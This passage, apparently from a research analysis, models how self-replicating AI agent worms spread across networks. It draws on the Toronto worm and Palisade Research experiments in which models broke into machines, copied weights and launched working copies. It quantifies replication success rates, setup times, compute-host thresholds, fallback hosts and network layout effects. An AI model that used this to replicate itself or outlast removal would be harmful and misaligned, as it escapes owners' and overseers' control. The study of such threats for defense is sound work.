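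When host capacity is the limit, how long pivot-only devices stay infected doesn't affect the threshold, because the number of new infections depends on how many compute hosts are running, and there are already more devices than those hosts can serve. Cleaning cameras would start to slow the outbreak only once the hosts had spare capacity. Targeting matters as much as it did in the strict case. If the agents aimed twice as many of their attacks at compute hosts, so that 4% of new infections were hosts, the outbreak would reach the threshold at an $m$ of 5 instead of 10.

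### How many agents one machine can serve

Memory is usually the first limit, because a server must hold the model and the intermediate results of every agent's text. In *TripleKV* (2026), a study of memory management for AI agents, each agent's stored results took up to 8 GiB (8.6 GB), which is in the same range as the earlier example of 6 GB for 30,000 tokens. At 6 GB per agent, and with a 16 GB model file loaded, a 24 GB gaming card has room for one agent and an 80 GB processor for about ten.

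Published figures for simultaneous requests can look much higher because they assume short texts. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JS²*, estimated that a 14-billion-parameter model could handle 38 requests on two RTX 4090 gaming cards and 156 on one A100, with prompts averaging about 1,500 tokens. In the coding-agent benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the average input is about 27,000 tokens. At that length, the same memory would hold two requests on the gaming cards and nearly nine on the A100.

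Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) report the most useful direct measurement in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. They used two H100 processors to run agents on a 27-billion-parameter model, the same size as the smallest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests. The table shows how fast each request generated text as they added agents. Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks are closer to hacking than DABStep's data-analysis tasks.

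| Agents at once | Terminal-Bench, tokens per second per request | DABStep, tokens per second per request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | — | 34 |
| 10 | — | 22 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 17 | — |
| 25 | 10 | — |

On this hardware, $m$ is therefore at least 15 for one kind of work and between 5 and 10 for the other. The slowdown came when memory ran out. Until then, the server could reuse about 98% of its stored results, but afterwards only 17 to 27%.

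The formula assumes that an overloaded host keeps working at its maximum rate, but on Terminal-Bench it did not. Total speed, calculated as the speed per agent times the number of agents, was at most 451 tokens a second for 15 agents and at most 258 for 25. On DABStep, total speed rose between 5 and 10 agents and then levelled off, as the formula assumes. An outbreak that overloaded its hosts could therefore spread more slowly than $R_0 m g$ implies, unless the hosts queued the excess requests.

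Smaller machines slow down under lighter loads. In *AgentServe*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran three agents at once on a single RTX A5000 workstation card, using models of only 3 and 7 billion parameters. Whenever the card processed a long new prompt for one agent, the other agents' output stalled.

At the other extreme, NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per processor on its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked processors, and 1.4 per processor on the older H200. Both figures are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model than those in the worm experiments. The comparison favors the newer product because NVIDIA's engineers tuned the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200. NVIDIA gives the speed requirement as 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis' announcement gives it as 20. At NVIDIA's reported rate, a full rack could serve about 4,100 agents.

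The last column of the next table gives the compute share an outbreak would need if $R_0$ were 5 and every compute host had the hardware in that row.

| Compute host | Model | Agents or requests at once | Compute share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 24 GB gaming card | 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | about 1 (calculated) | 20% |
| Two RTX 4090s | 14 billion | about 2 (recalculated from Wen and colleagues) | 10% |
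| One A100 | Toronto worm's model | about 3 (Guan and colleagues) | 7% |
| One RTX PRO 6000 | Toronto worm's model | about 6 (Guan and colleagues) | 3% |
| Two H100s | 27 billion | 5 to 15 (Yuan and colleagues) | 1.3–4% |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 4,100 (from NVIDIA's figure) | 0.005% |

Some of these figures count requests handled at once, and a host can serve more agents than that because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish. Inference took up 71 to 98% of the running time in Yuan and colleagues' tests, while Wen and colleagues measured 60 to 72% on web-search tasks and nearly 100% on coding. At 60%, a host that handles six requests at once could serve ten agents. Waiting agents still need their stored results, though. *TripleKV* reports that when many agents ran at once, up to 14 were waiting for a turn, over half of them because the server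 had to load their results back into memory.

Hacking may also need more memory than typical agent work. On Terminal-Bench, the agents running the 27-billion-parameter model accumulated about 79,000 tokens in failed runs and 44,000 in successful ones, because error messages and retries pile up. More than half of the Toronto worm's attempts to take over a machine failed, so its histories could also grow long. The worm's harness limits the memory needed by giving the model only selected parts of the history at each step, which presumably helps explain how the worm could run several requests on one processor.

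### Mixed hardware

Real networks contain several kinds of compute host, and those with the most capacity tend to be the rarest. The product $mg$ is the average number of agents that one infected machine's hardware can support, so the contributions from different kinds of host add up. With an $R_0$ of 5, the total has to exceed 0.2.

Suppose 3% of the vulnerable machines in an office have a gaming card that serves one agent, and 0.3% are workstations that serve ten. Each group contributes 0.03, so the total is 0.06 and $R_c$ is 0.3. The outbreak dies out, even though borrowed reasoning makes it almost twice as infectious as in the strict case. In the engineering firm described earlier, which has 150 powerful workstations among 1,000 computers, if each workstation served just two agents and all the machines were equally vulnerable, $R_c$ would be 1.5.

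A smaller model can run on more machines and leaves more memory free on each. At 4 bits, a 9-billion-parameter model leaves about 18 GB free on a 24 GB card, enough for three agents at 6 GB each instead of one. However, nobody has shown that a model this small can break into machines at a useful rate.

Averages are misleading for the largest systems. An average of one GB300 rack per 20,000 infected machines would meet the threshold by itself, but an outbreak of that size might not include a rack, and its growth could change abruptly once an agent got into one.

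### The Toronto experiment

The best evidence that a device can spread the worm by using a model on another machine comes from Guan and colleagues' experiment at the University of Toronto. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines: 20 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows machines, four small devices such as a printer and a camera, and five Linux machines designated as GPU hosts. The GPU hosts therefore made up 15% of the network. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU. In an ordinary office, probably well under 1% of machines have that much graphics memory.

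Each of the 15 runs started with one agent on one attacking machine and continued for seven days without human help. The researchers gave every machine at least one known weakness, installed no defensive software and let every machine reach every other. They call this flat layout a worst case and expect even basic segmentation to substantially limit the spread.

On average, the agents found weaknesses in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and left running copies of themselves on 20.4. The longest chains reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1. Guan and colleagues report that the agents took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3 gives 73.8%, which suggests that they counted only the machines in which the agents had found weaknesses.

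Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, mostly because of errors in the model's code. Once an agent had control, it managed to start a copy 88% of the time. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies retried the machines that had resisted. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model, and Guan and colleagues report that the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

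The main runs did not test what happens when reasoning is scarce. The researchers wanted to run all 15 experiments at once on 30 graphics processors, so they put the processors in a shared pool outside the simulated networks. The five GPU hosts in each network had no graphics processors of their own, so an agent that captured one started more copies there without enlarging the pool. In effect, every infected machine was a pivot-only device, including the five meant to be compute hosts.

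The pool consisted of 20 RTX PRO 6000s, which handled about six requests each, and 10 A100s, which handled about three each. Together they handled about 150 requests at once, an average of 10 requests and two processors per run. A worm with this arrangement has a fixed capacity of 10 simultaneous requests from the start. In the formula, by contrast, capacity grows with the number of infected compute hosts, and the threshold depends on whether it grows fast enough.

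The researchers compare the pool to that of a worm that has already captured a small number of GPU hosts. Their results for individual machines suggest that agents took over an average of 3.7 of the five designated GPU hosts per run, though one of the five was misconfigured and impossible to break into in 10 of the 15 runs. If the model had then installed at the success rate measured in a separate test, described below, a run would have ended with two or three working hosts, or roughly 8 to 15 places. The pool was therefore about the right size for the end of a run but too large for the beginning. A worm that started with a single A100 would have had three places, so its fourth busy agent would have had to wait unless the worm had captured a host by then.

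Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker starting from one machine capable of inference, which could become a bottleneck. They argue that the pool did not inflate overall success rates, because the worm is designed to fall back on inference services it already has. This argument is reasonable for the success of each attempt, but less so for the number of machines infected. The worm was still spreading late in the runs, with copies running on about half the network after five days and 62% after seven, so a slower worm would have infected fewer machines by the end.

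They also describe the early spread as linear, whereas the epidemic equations predict exponential growth at first. A fixed supply of reasoning would produce linear growth, since a fixed number of busy agents infects a fixed number of machines per day. But that supply probably wasn't the constraint in the first days, when each run had only a few agents. Averaging runs that take off at different times can also make growth look linear, so the linear growth is weak evidence that a shortage of reasoning limited the spread.

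### Installing the model on a captured host

Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, using real graphics processors on the five GPU hosts. They gave the agent administrator access from the start, so the test measured only whether it could set up the model, get it to answer requests and launch a copy that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). On the same machines, it launched a copy that relied on a model running elsewhere in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%).

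The researchers blame most of the gap on the extra software that a model server needs, and expect a better harness to close much of it. With only 32 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, and using the same five machines for all the attempts adds further uncertainty.

A compute host can still serve as a pivot-only device if the model fails to install. In the Toronto worm, an agent that couldn't start a local model could launch an ordinary copy instead. Some compute hosts therefore add to the demand for reasoning without adding to the supply. If copies on compute hosts get a working model 73% as often as ordinary copies succeed (68.8 divided by 93.8), the effective compute share in the running example falls from 2% to about 1.5%. The reasoning capacity needed for growth then rises from 10 to nearly 14.

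### When a compute host disappears

A pivot-only device depends on its compute host for as long as it operates. If the host's owner switches it off, the devices it served stay infected but can't do anything new unless they find another host. The Toronto worm redirects requests to other GPU hosts when one is overloaded or unavailable.

Suppose an outbreak consists of two compute hosts and 98 pivot-only devices, split evenly between the hosts. The table shows how many agents can run at full speed before and after one host disappears.

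| Reasoning capacity ($m$) | Both hosts working | One host left, no fallback | One host left, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 99 |

A fallback helps immediately only if the remaining host has room. At a capacity of 20, that host already has more agents than it can serve, so sending it requests from 49 more devices doesn't increase the number of attacks. Those devices do give the outbreak more places to attack from, which could matter in a divided network. At a capacity of 100, the remaining host can serve every stranded device, so the loss barely slows the outbreak.

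A fallback also lets stranded devices immediately fill the empty places on a newly infected compute host, which starts with only its own agent. Without a fallback, the host has to fill them with machines infected by its own agent and the devices that agent recruits. At the rates in the running example, filling 15 places this way takes about three days, and by then owners have removed nearly half of such hosts. A rough calculation with average values suggests that growth requires a capacity of about 15 if hosts share no devices, compared with 10 if they share all devices freely. At a capacity of 20, $R_c$ is 2 with free sharing and about 1.3 without any.

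Guan and colleagues write that their worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies can shift to other GPU hosts. The worm is designed to do this, but the main runs didn't test it. In those runs, each copy sent its requests up through the chain of machines that had infected it to the first attacking machine, which passed them to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would have cut off reasoning for every copy in the run.

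Long chains are fragile for the same reason. A copy in the fifth generation has four machines between it and the first one. If each of the four has a 10% chance of being offline at a given moment, the copy can reach its model only 66% of the time. An agent that contacts several hosts directly avoids this problem, if the network allows those connections.

Small outbreaks can also lose all their compute hosts by chance. At a compute share of 2%, an outbreak of 100 machines has about two compute hosts. If each independently has a 50% chance of being removed within a week, and no new ones join, there is a one in four chance that both will be gone by the end of the week. With ten compute hosts, the chance of losing all of them would be about one in a thousand. The formula for $R_c$ is therefore least reliable early in an outbreak, when losing one machine can leave the rest without a running model.

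Infected devices that are cut off from the model may still pose a threat. Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged administrator passwords for the test network with the worm in one run, which they excluded from their main results. The agents found the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand but missed one, which still had access to the shared pool and used the passwords to start a second wave. If the researchers had shut down the pool instead, the agents would have had no model to call, but the machines would have stayed infected, and any copies still running could have resumed once the pool came back.

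## How copying time sets the speed of spread

An agent on a pivot-only device can start work as soon as it reaches a model on another machine. A new compute host takes longer to become useful because it needs its own copy of the weights. This delay could slow an outbreak even when $R_c$ is far above 1.

A weight-carrying agent has to find a suitable machine, break into it, copy the weights there and start inference. Copying the weights and starting inference delay each new host once. But the agent has to search and break in again for every machine, so those steps limit how many it can infect before somebody removes it. In the equations, slow copying therefore lengthens the generation time, while slow searching mainly lowers $R_c$.

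### Moving the weights

The time a transfer takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

$$\text{transfer time} = \frac{8 \times \text{bytes}}{\text{bits per second}}$$

The largest model in Air and colleagues' tests had to copy 119 GB of weights, or 952 gigabits. That takes about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 2.6 hours at 100 megabits per second. The table gives theoretical minimum transfer times for several files, assuming that nothing else is using the connection.

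| File | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (404 bytes) | 0.2 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.003 ms | 0.0003 ms |
| 9 billion parameters, 4 bits (5.5 GB) | 37 min | 7 min | 44 s | 4 s |
| 27 billion, 4 bits (16 GB) | 1.8 h | 21 min | 2 min | 13 s |
| 27 billion, 16 bits (54 GB) | 6 h | 1.2 h | 7 min | 43 s |
| 122 billion, about 8 bits (119 GB) | 13 h | 2.6 h | 16 min | 1.6 min |

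Moore and colleagues calculated that a machine with a 100-megabit connection could in principle send more than 30,000 copies of the Slammer worm per second. The same connection could send nine copies of the 119 GB model per day.

They also distinguished worms limited by latency from worms limited by bandwidth. Code Red spent most of its time waiting for the machines it contacted to reply or time out. Slammer didn't wait for replies, so it spread as fast as its connections allowed. Bandwidth could limit a weight-carrying agent for a different reason, which is the size of each copy. On a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, an agent could send fewer than two copies of the largest model a day, however quickly it broke into other machines. At 1 gigabit per second it could send 90 a day, and breaking in would probably be the slower step.

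The attacking machine's upload speed doesn't always matter. In most of the successful runs in Air and colleagues' tests, the agents copied the weights directly from the machine they started on, but some agents downloaded the same public model from Hugging Face. The speed of that download depends on the new machine's connection, and Hugging Face could refuse it.

After the weights arrive, the new host has to load them into the graphics processor's memory. Reading 119 GB from a drive at half a gigabyte per second takes about four minutes. Installing the software that serves the model takes more time, and many attempts fail at this step.

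Large transfers are also easier to notice. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes this point about current models in general, and outside experts told Live Science the same about monitored company networks. If they are right, large weights would both delay infections and shorten them.

### The Palisade experiment

The best measurements of the whole process come from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research. In a typical run, they put an agent on one machine and a web application with a single security flaw on another. They instructed the agent to break into the second machine and set up a working model there, but did not tell it what the flaw was. They ran over 1,000 experiments, varying the flaws, instructions and software.

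The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it can install another model, and the copies it makes are much less capable than Opus.

The table counts only runs in which the model did not refuse the task.

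| Model | Runs | Gained full control | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
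| GPT-5, August 2025 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 (33%) |

The improvement in the Claude models came entirely from better copying. Opus 4 already broke into the target every time, but it moved the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and often started the server, but the model on it rarely responded to requests. On targets this easy, breaking in was easier than installing a large piece of software on an unfamiliar machine.

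The open-weight models failed at different points. The 27-billion-parameter model moved its weights in 27 of the 28 runs in which it gained control, but in 11 of those it never got the new server running. The 122-billion-parameter model failed earlier in most of its runs. Its main agent was supposed to hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh context, but did so in only half of the runs in which it gained control. The two common causes of failure were running out of context and transfers timing out.

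Counting refusals lowers some of these rates considerably. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, so GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. Leaving refusals out is reasonable for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can retrain a model not to refuse, but less reasonable for models that only their developers can retrain.

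Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. To test whether copies could keep spreading by themselves, the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, which copied itself to one in Finland, which copied itself to one in India. Each hop required finding a different flaw, and no human helped. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

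The transfers probably took only a small part of that time. If the model used 16 bits per parameter and the machines had 1-gigabit connections, each transfer would have taken about 7 of the 54 minutes.

The chain shows how long successful copying takes, but not how often copying succeeds. If every hop succeeded 33% of the time, about one chain in 27 would get through three hops. In a separate series with the 122-billion-parameter model, the researchers saved each successful copy and started the next set of runs from it. The success rate was 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets and their flaws also changed from hop to hop, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that copies of copies work less well.

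The test conditions favored the agents. Every target had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Because every target also had suitable graphics processors and the prompt named the machine to attack, the 54 minutes include almost no time for finding a host. That step would slow down most if few machines had suitable processors.

### What the simulator assumes

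Palisade's online simulator extends these results to more machines. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Under these assumptions, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The researchers call this an upper limit rather than a realistic estimate.

The simulator extends a branching model, in which each copy goes on to make further copies. In a simple version, every copy attacks one new machine per round and succeeds with probability $p$, so after $n$ rounds the expected number of copies is

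$$(1+p)^n$$

Sixteen rounds of 45 minutes fit into 12 hours, and $1.81^{16}$ is about 13,000. This formula therefore gives the published figure if every copy is as good at replicating as Opus 4.6.

But in the experiment, Opus installed a Qwen model that succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. If the original agent keeps its 81% success rate and all the copies have Qwen's rate, the same calculation gives about 65 copies after 12 hours instead of 13,000. The larger number would apply only if Opus could copy itself or an equally skilled open-weight model were available.

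The 27-billion-parameter model, which actually copied itself in 16 of 48 runs, would produce about 100 copies in 12 hours. That number is very uncertain even under the simulator's assumptions, because small errors in the success rate compound over 16 rounds. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%, which would give between about 23 and 500 copies.

The least realistic assumption is that targets are unlimited. The Qwen model that Opus installed ran on two H100s in the tests, so 13,000 copies would need about 26,000 H100s on machines the agent could find and break into. Only about 120 of the exposed Ollama servers discussed earlier appeared to be running models large enough to need datacenter hardware. Many other servers surely have suitable hardware, but a lack of easy targets would still limit an outbreak of this size long before time did.

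The simulator's adjustable settings also don't include a removal rate. This matters little over 12 hours, since defenders who take 10 days on average to remove a machine would remove only about 5% of them in that time, but it matters a great deal over several weeks. If copies last forever and targets never run out, any success rate above zero eventually produces an enormous outbreak, so the model has no threshold for an outbreak.

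The Toronto worm spread through 5.1 generations in a week, or up to 33 hours per generation, while Palisade's chain took 54 minutes per hop. Copying weights can't explain the worm's slower pace, because its main runs didn't copy any weights. Guan and colleagues attribute the pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required. At an assumed 20 seconds per call, 300 calls take 100 minutes, and the agents often had to try a machine more than once. The researchers expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten this time.

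### From setup time to growth rate

The SEIR model makes it possible to calculate how much a delay of 45 minutes slows an outbreak. In the following equations, $e$ is the fraction of vulnerable machines that are compute hosts still being set up, and $i$ is the fraction that are compute hosts with a working agent. The average setup time is $L$, and a working agent lasts $D$ days on average before somebody removes it. Since it captures $R_c$ new compute hosts in that time, it captures $R_c/D$ per day. Early in the outbreak, while targets are plentiful,

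$$\frac{de}{dt} = \frac{R_c}{D}\,i - \frac{e}{L}, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \frac{e}{L} - \frac{i}{D}$$

After a short time, both groups grow at the same exponential rate $r$, so $de/dt = re$ and $di/dt = ri$. Putting these into the equations and rearranging gives

$$\left(r+\frac{1}{L}\right)e = \frac{R_c}{D}\,i, \qquad \left(r+\frac{1}{D}\right)i = \frac{e}{L}$$

Multiplying the two equations together cancels $e$ and $i$. Multiplying the result by $LD$ leaves

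$$(1+rL)(1+rD) = R_c$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula for diseases with a latent period. It appears in Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, and Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, obtains it from the SEIR equations by a slightly different route. For agents, solving it for $r$ gives

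$$r = \frac{-(L+D) + \sqrt{(L+D)^2 + 4LD(R_c-1)}}{2LD}$$

and the doubling time is $\ln 2/r$. The growth rate is zero when $R_c$ is exactly 1, whatever the value of $L$. A longer setup time therefore slows an outbreak without moving its threshold, unless defenders remove a substantial share of machines before setup finishes.

Palisade's measurements suggest an $L$ of about 45 minutes, the middle of the 30-to-60-minute range. This estimate is slightly too high, because the measured time includes breaking in as well as copying. The table assumes that an infection lasts $D = 10$ days on average. It compares an $L$ of 45 minutes with instant copying and with a full day of setup, which might be realistic for a large model on a slow home connection.

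| $R_c$ | Doubling time, instant copying | Doubling time, $L$ = 45 minutes | Doubling time, $L$ = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 69 days | 70 days | 77 days |
| 2 | 6.9 days | 7.0 days | 8.2 days |
| 5 | 42 hours | 42 hours | 58 hours |
| 20 | 8.8 hours | 9.3 hours | 18 hours |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 2.1 hours | 6.3 hours |

At an $R_c$ of 2, infections double about every 7 days, and making the copying instant would shorten that by only an hour. Near the threshold, the formula simplifies to

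$$r \approx \frac{R_c-1}{L+D}$$

so what matters is how long setup takes compared with how long infections last. Adding 45 minutes to 10 days changes very little.

Changes in $R_c$ affect the speed of spread much more than changes in copying speed do. Suppose $R_0$ is 5 and each compute host can serve 10 agents. With a compute share of 2.2%, $R_c$ is 1.1 and infections take 70 days to double. A compute share of 4.4% raises $R_c$ to 2.2 and cuts the doubling time to about 6 days, a reduction that no improvement in copying speed could come close to matching.

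Copying time matters more in very fast outbreaks. At an $R_c$ of 100, the doubling time is three times as long with a one-day setup as with a 45-minute setup. Setup becomes the main limit roughly when $R_c$ exceeds $D/L$, which is 320 for a 45-minute setup. Above that threshold, a working agent would capture new compute hosts more often than once every 45 minutes.

### How long an infection lasts

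Air and colleagues compare their replication times with a median enterprise detection time of 10 days, from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time intruders went undetected in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage groups it was 122 days.

Mandiant's figures are medians, but the formula uses the average $D$, which is longer than the median if a few infections last a very long time. If infections end at a constant rate, a median of 14 days corresponds to an average of about 20. The figures also exclude the time defenders need to remove an intruder after detecting it. However, espionage groups work hard to stay hidden, and an agent that keeps a graphics processor busy all day might be noticed sooner. Mandiant's figures also describe break-ins at whole organizations, and a single machine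 may be cleaned much earlier or later.

For example, an agent that captures one compute host every five days has an $R_c$ of 2 if it lasts 10 days, and infections double in about a week. If it lasts 20 days, $R_c$ is 4 and the doubling time falls to 4.6 days. If it lasts five days, $R_c$ is 1 and the outbreak doesn't grow.

As with Code Red, estimating an outbreak's reproduction number from its speed requires separate data on removal. If the number of compute hosts running the agent doubled every day, $R_c$ would be about 8 if infections lasted 10 days and about 15 if they lasted 20. The setup time would hardly affect either estimate. Ma also describes the difficulty of deciding how much of an outbreak to use when measuring its growth rate. The first few infections depend heavily on chance, but including later data makes growth look too slow because targets have begun to run out. Ma concludes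 that no reliable method exists for choosing the period.

### When the infections happen

The formula also assumes that a working agent captures hosts at a steady rate until somebody removes it. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that the relationship between growth and the reproduction number depends on both the average generation time and how generation times vary. In the SEIR model, the average generation time is $L+D$, but some infections happen much earlier. Those early infections start spreading sooner, which speeds up growth more than the late ones slow it down.

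For a given reproduction number and average generation time $T$, growth is slowest when every infection takes exactly the same time. The relationship is then

$$R_c = e^{rT}$$

With a $T$ of 10 days, an outbreak with an $R_c$ of 2 would double every 10 days instead of every 7. At an $R_c$ of 100, it would double every 36 hours instead of every 2 hours. In a medical example from Wallinga and Lipsitch, the choice between two common formulas changes the estimated reproduction number of hepatitis C from 2.9 to 6.8.

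No real agent would wait exactly 10 days before each infection, so 36 hours is an extreme case. But a cautious agent might spend several days studying a network before attacking, and its outbreak would grow more slowly than the table shows. The 2-hour doubling time is realistic only if new copies start attacking almost immediately and continue without a break.

### Scarcity and speed

Palisade's results give some idea of what an $R_c$ of 100 would require. An agent that made one attempt every 45 minutes for 10 days would make 320 attempts. At the 33% success rate of the 27-billion-parameter model, it would produce about 107 working copies, and infections would double about every 2 hours. This assumes the agent never runs out of easy targets and that every target is a compute host, as in the experiment.

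Suppose only 2% of the vulnerable machines are compute hosts, the agent cannot tell which ones, and, as in the strict case, pivot-only devices cannot use a model running elsewhere. The same 320 attempts then produce about two working copies, and the doubling time rises from about 2 hours to nearly a week, even though copying is just as fast. The agent might manage more than 320 attempts, since it has no weights to copy to pivot-only devices, but machines outside a laboratory would be harder to break into than Palisade's targets.

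Near the threshold, the scarcity of compute hosts affects an outbreak's speed far more than copying time does. If the compute share in this example rose from 2% to 4%, infections would double in a little over two days, while a connection ten times as fast would save less than an hour.

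## How network layout changes the threshold

The thresholds so far assume random mixing, in which an infected machine can reach every vulnerable machine equally easily. On real networks, most pairs of machines can't connect. Firewalls block traffic between parts of a network, known as segments or subnets. Home routers use address translation, which lets many devices share one public address and normally stops outside machines from starting a connection to them. A few machines, such as file servers and login servers, are hubs that almost all other machines connect to.

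The network layout determines how many machines a weight-carrying agent can reach and whether any of them are compute hosts. At a compute share of 2%, one agent may have no compute hosts within reach while another has many.

White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, studied six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs and found that even successful viruses took months or years to become widespread. They attributed the slow pace partly to people swapping disks and programs mostly with the same few others. An infected machine soon had mainly infected neighbors, so only machines at the edge of the infected area could infect new ones. In their models, growth under these conditions can be roughly linear instead of exponential. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) gives the same explanation for the slower-than-exponential spread in the records.

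### Average contacts and the largest eigenvalue

In 1991, Kephart and White published a model that represents computers as points, with an arrow from one to another if the first can infect the second. Arrows suit modern networks because address translation means many connections can be started from only one side. For example, a laptop at home can contact a server, but the server can't start a connection to the laptop.

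Let $\beta_\ell$ be the rate at which an infected machine infects a susceptible neighbor along one link, $\mu$ the removal rate as before, and $\langle k \rangle$ the average number of links per machine. An infection can then persist if

$$\frac{\beta_\ell}{\mu} > \frac{1}{\langle k \rangle}$$

This condition is equivalent to $R_0 > 1$, since $\beta_\ell \langle k \rangle$ is the total infection rate of an average machine. It applies if all machines have similar numbers of links and the links don't form local groups. Jin's *Applying Epidemiology in Computer Virus Prevention* summarizes Kephart and White's findings for other layouts. If each machine has only a few contacts, epidemics become less likely and infect fewer machines. If the contacts are also local, infections always grow more slowly, but the threshold doesn't always change.

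Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, found a condition that doesn't require similar numbers of links. They had presented an earlier version in 2003. Their method writes the network as a matrix with one row and one column per machine, containing a 1 wherever two machines have a link and a 0 everywhere else. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the infection can persist if

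$$\frac{\beta_\ell}{\mu} > \frac{1}{\lambda_1}$$

The reasoning is similar to that for the next-generation matrix. Multiplying by the adjacency matrix moves the infection one step along every link, and $\lambda_1$ is the factor by which the number of possible routes grows with each step.

The table compares the two conditions on the six networks that Chakrabarti and colleagues tested. The averages and thresholds are calculated from their counts of points and links.

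| Network | Points | Average links | $\lambda_1$ | Threshold from the average | Threshold from $\lambda_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 256 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Artificial network with hubs | 3,000 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 0.25 | 0.087 |
| Star with one hub | 10,001 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Map of the internet | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75 | 0.18 | 0.013 |
| Enron email | 33,696 | 21.5 | 118 | 0.047 | 0.008 |
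| Email at a research institute | 1,049 | 70.6 | 83 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The average predicts the threshold well for the random network and the research institute's email, but poorly wherever hubs dominate. On the internet map, an infection could persist at a thirteenth of the rate that the average predicts. But each point on that map is an entire network run by one operator, so the result doesn't directly describe individual computers.

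In the star, 10,000 outer machines connect only to the hub. At the threshold, where $\beta_\ell/\mu$ is 0.01, an infected hub infects about 100 outer machines before the infection is removed from it. Each of those machines has about a 1% chance of reinfecting the hub, so on average they reinfect it once. This reinfection can sustain an infection that would die out quickly on an ordinary network with two links per machine.

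The example assumes, as the theorem does, that a cleaned machine can catch the infection again. If the hub's owner cleans the hub and closes the weakness, the outer machines have nothing left to infect. The theorem also assumes that every link works in both directions at the same rate, and its derivation treats infections at neighboring machines as independent. Chakrabarti and colleagues checked the independence assumption with simulations on all six networks, and infections died out below the predicted threshold and survived above it. One-way links would generally raise the threshold, because an infection often couldn't return the way it came.

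In the strict case, where an agent can reason only on its own machine, the matrix should include only the links between compute hosts. Suppose 200 of the star's outer machines, or 2%, are compute hosts. If the hub is one too, $\lambda_1$ falls from 100 to about 14, the square root of 200, and the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.07. If the hub can't run the model, no two compute hosts are linked, so $\lambda_1$ is zero and the agent can't spread at any infection rate. But if the hub can relay an agent's requests and commands, the 200 compute hosts can reach one another through it.

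### Networks with very large hubs

Scale-free networks are an extreme case, in which most points have few links and a small number have very many. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that an infection can persist on a very large network of this kind at any infection rate above zero. They simulated the SIS model on networks of up to 8.5 million points and found no threshold. As such a network grows, its largest hubs gain links, and eventually one has enough to keep even a weak infection alive.

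A missing threshold doesn't mean a large outbreak. For their simulated network, which averages six links per point, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive an approximate steady level of infection:

$$i \approx 2e^{-\mu/(3\beta_\ell)}$$

About 7% of machines carry the infection when $\beta_\ell/\mu$ is 0.1, about 0.25% when it is 0.05, and about 0.003% when it is 0.03. This agrees with the paper's virus data, in which strains typically survived for months or more than a year while infecting few computers.

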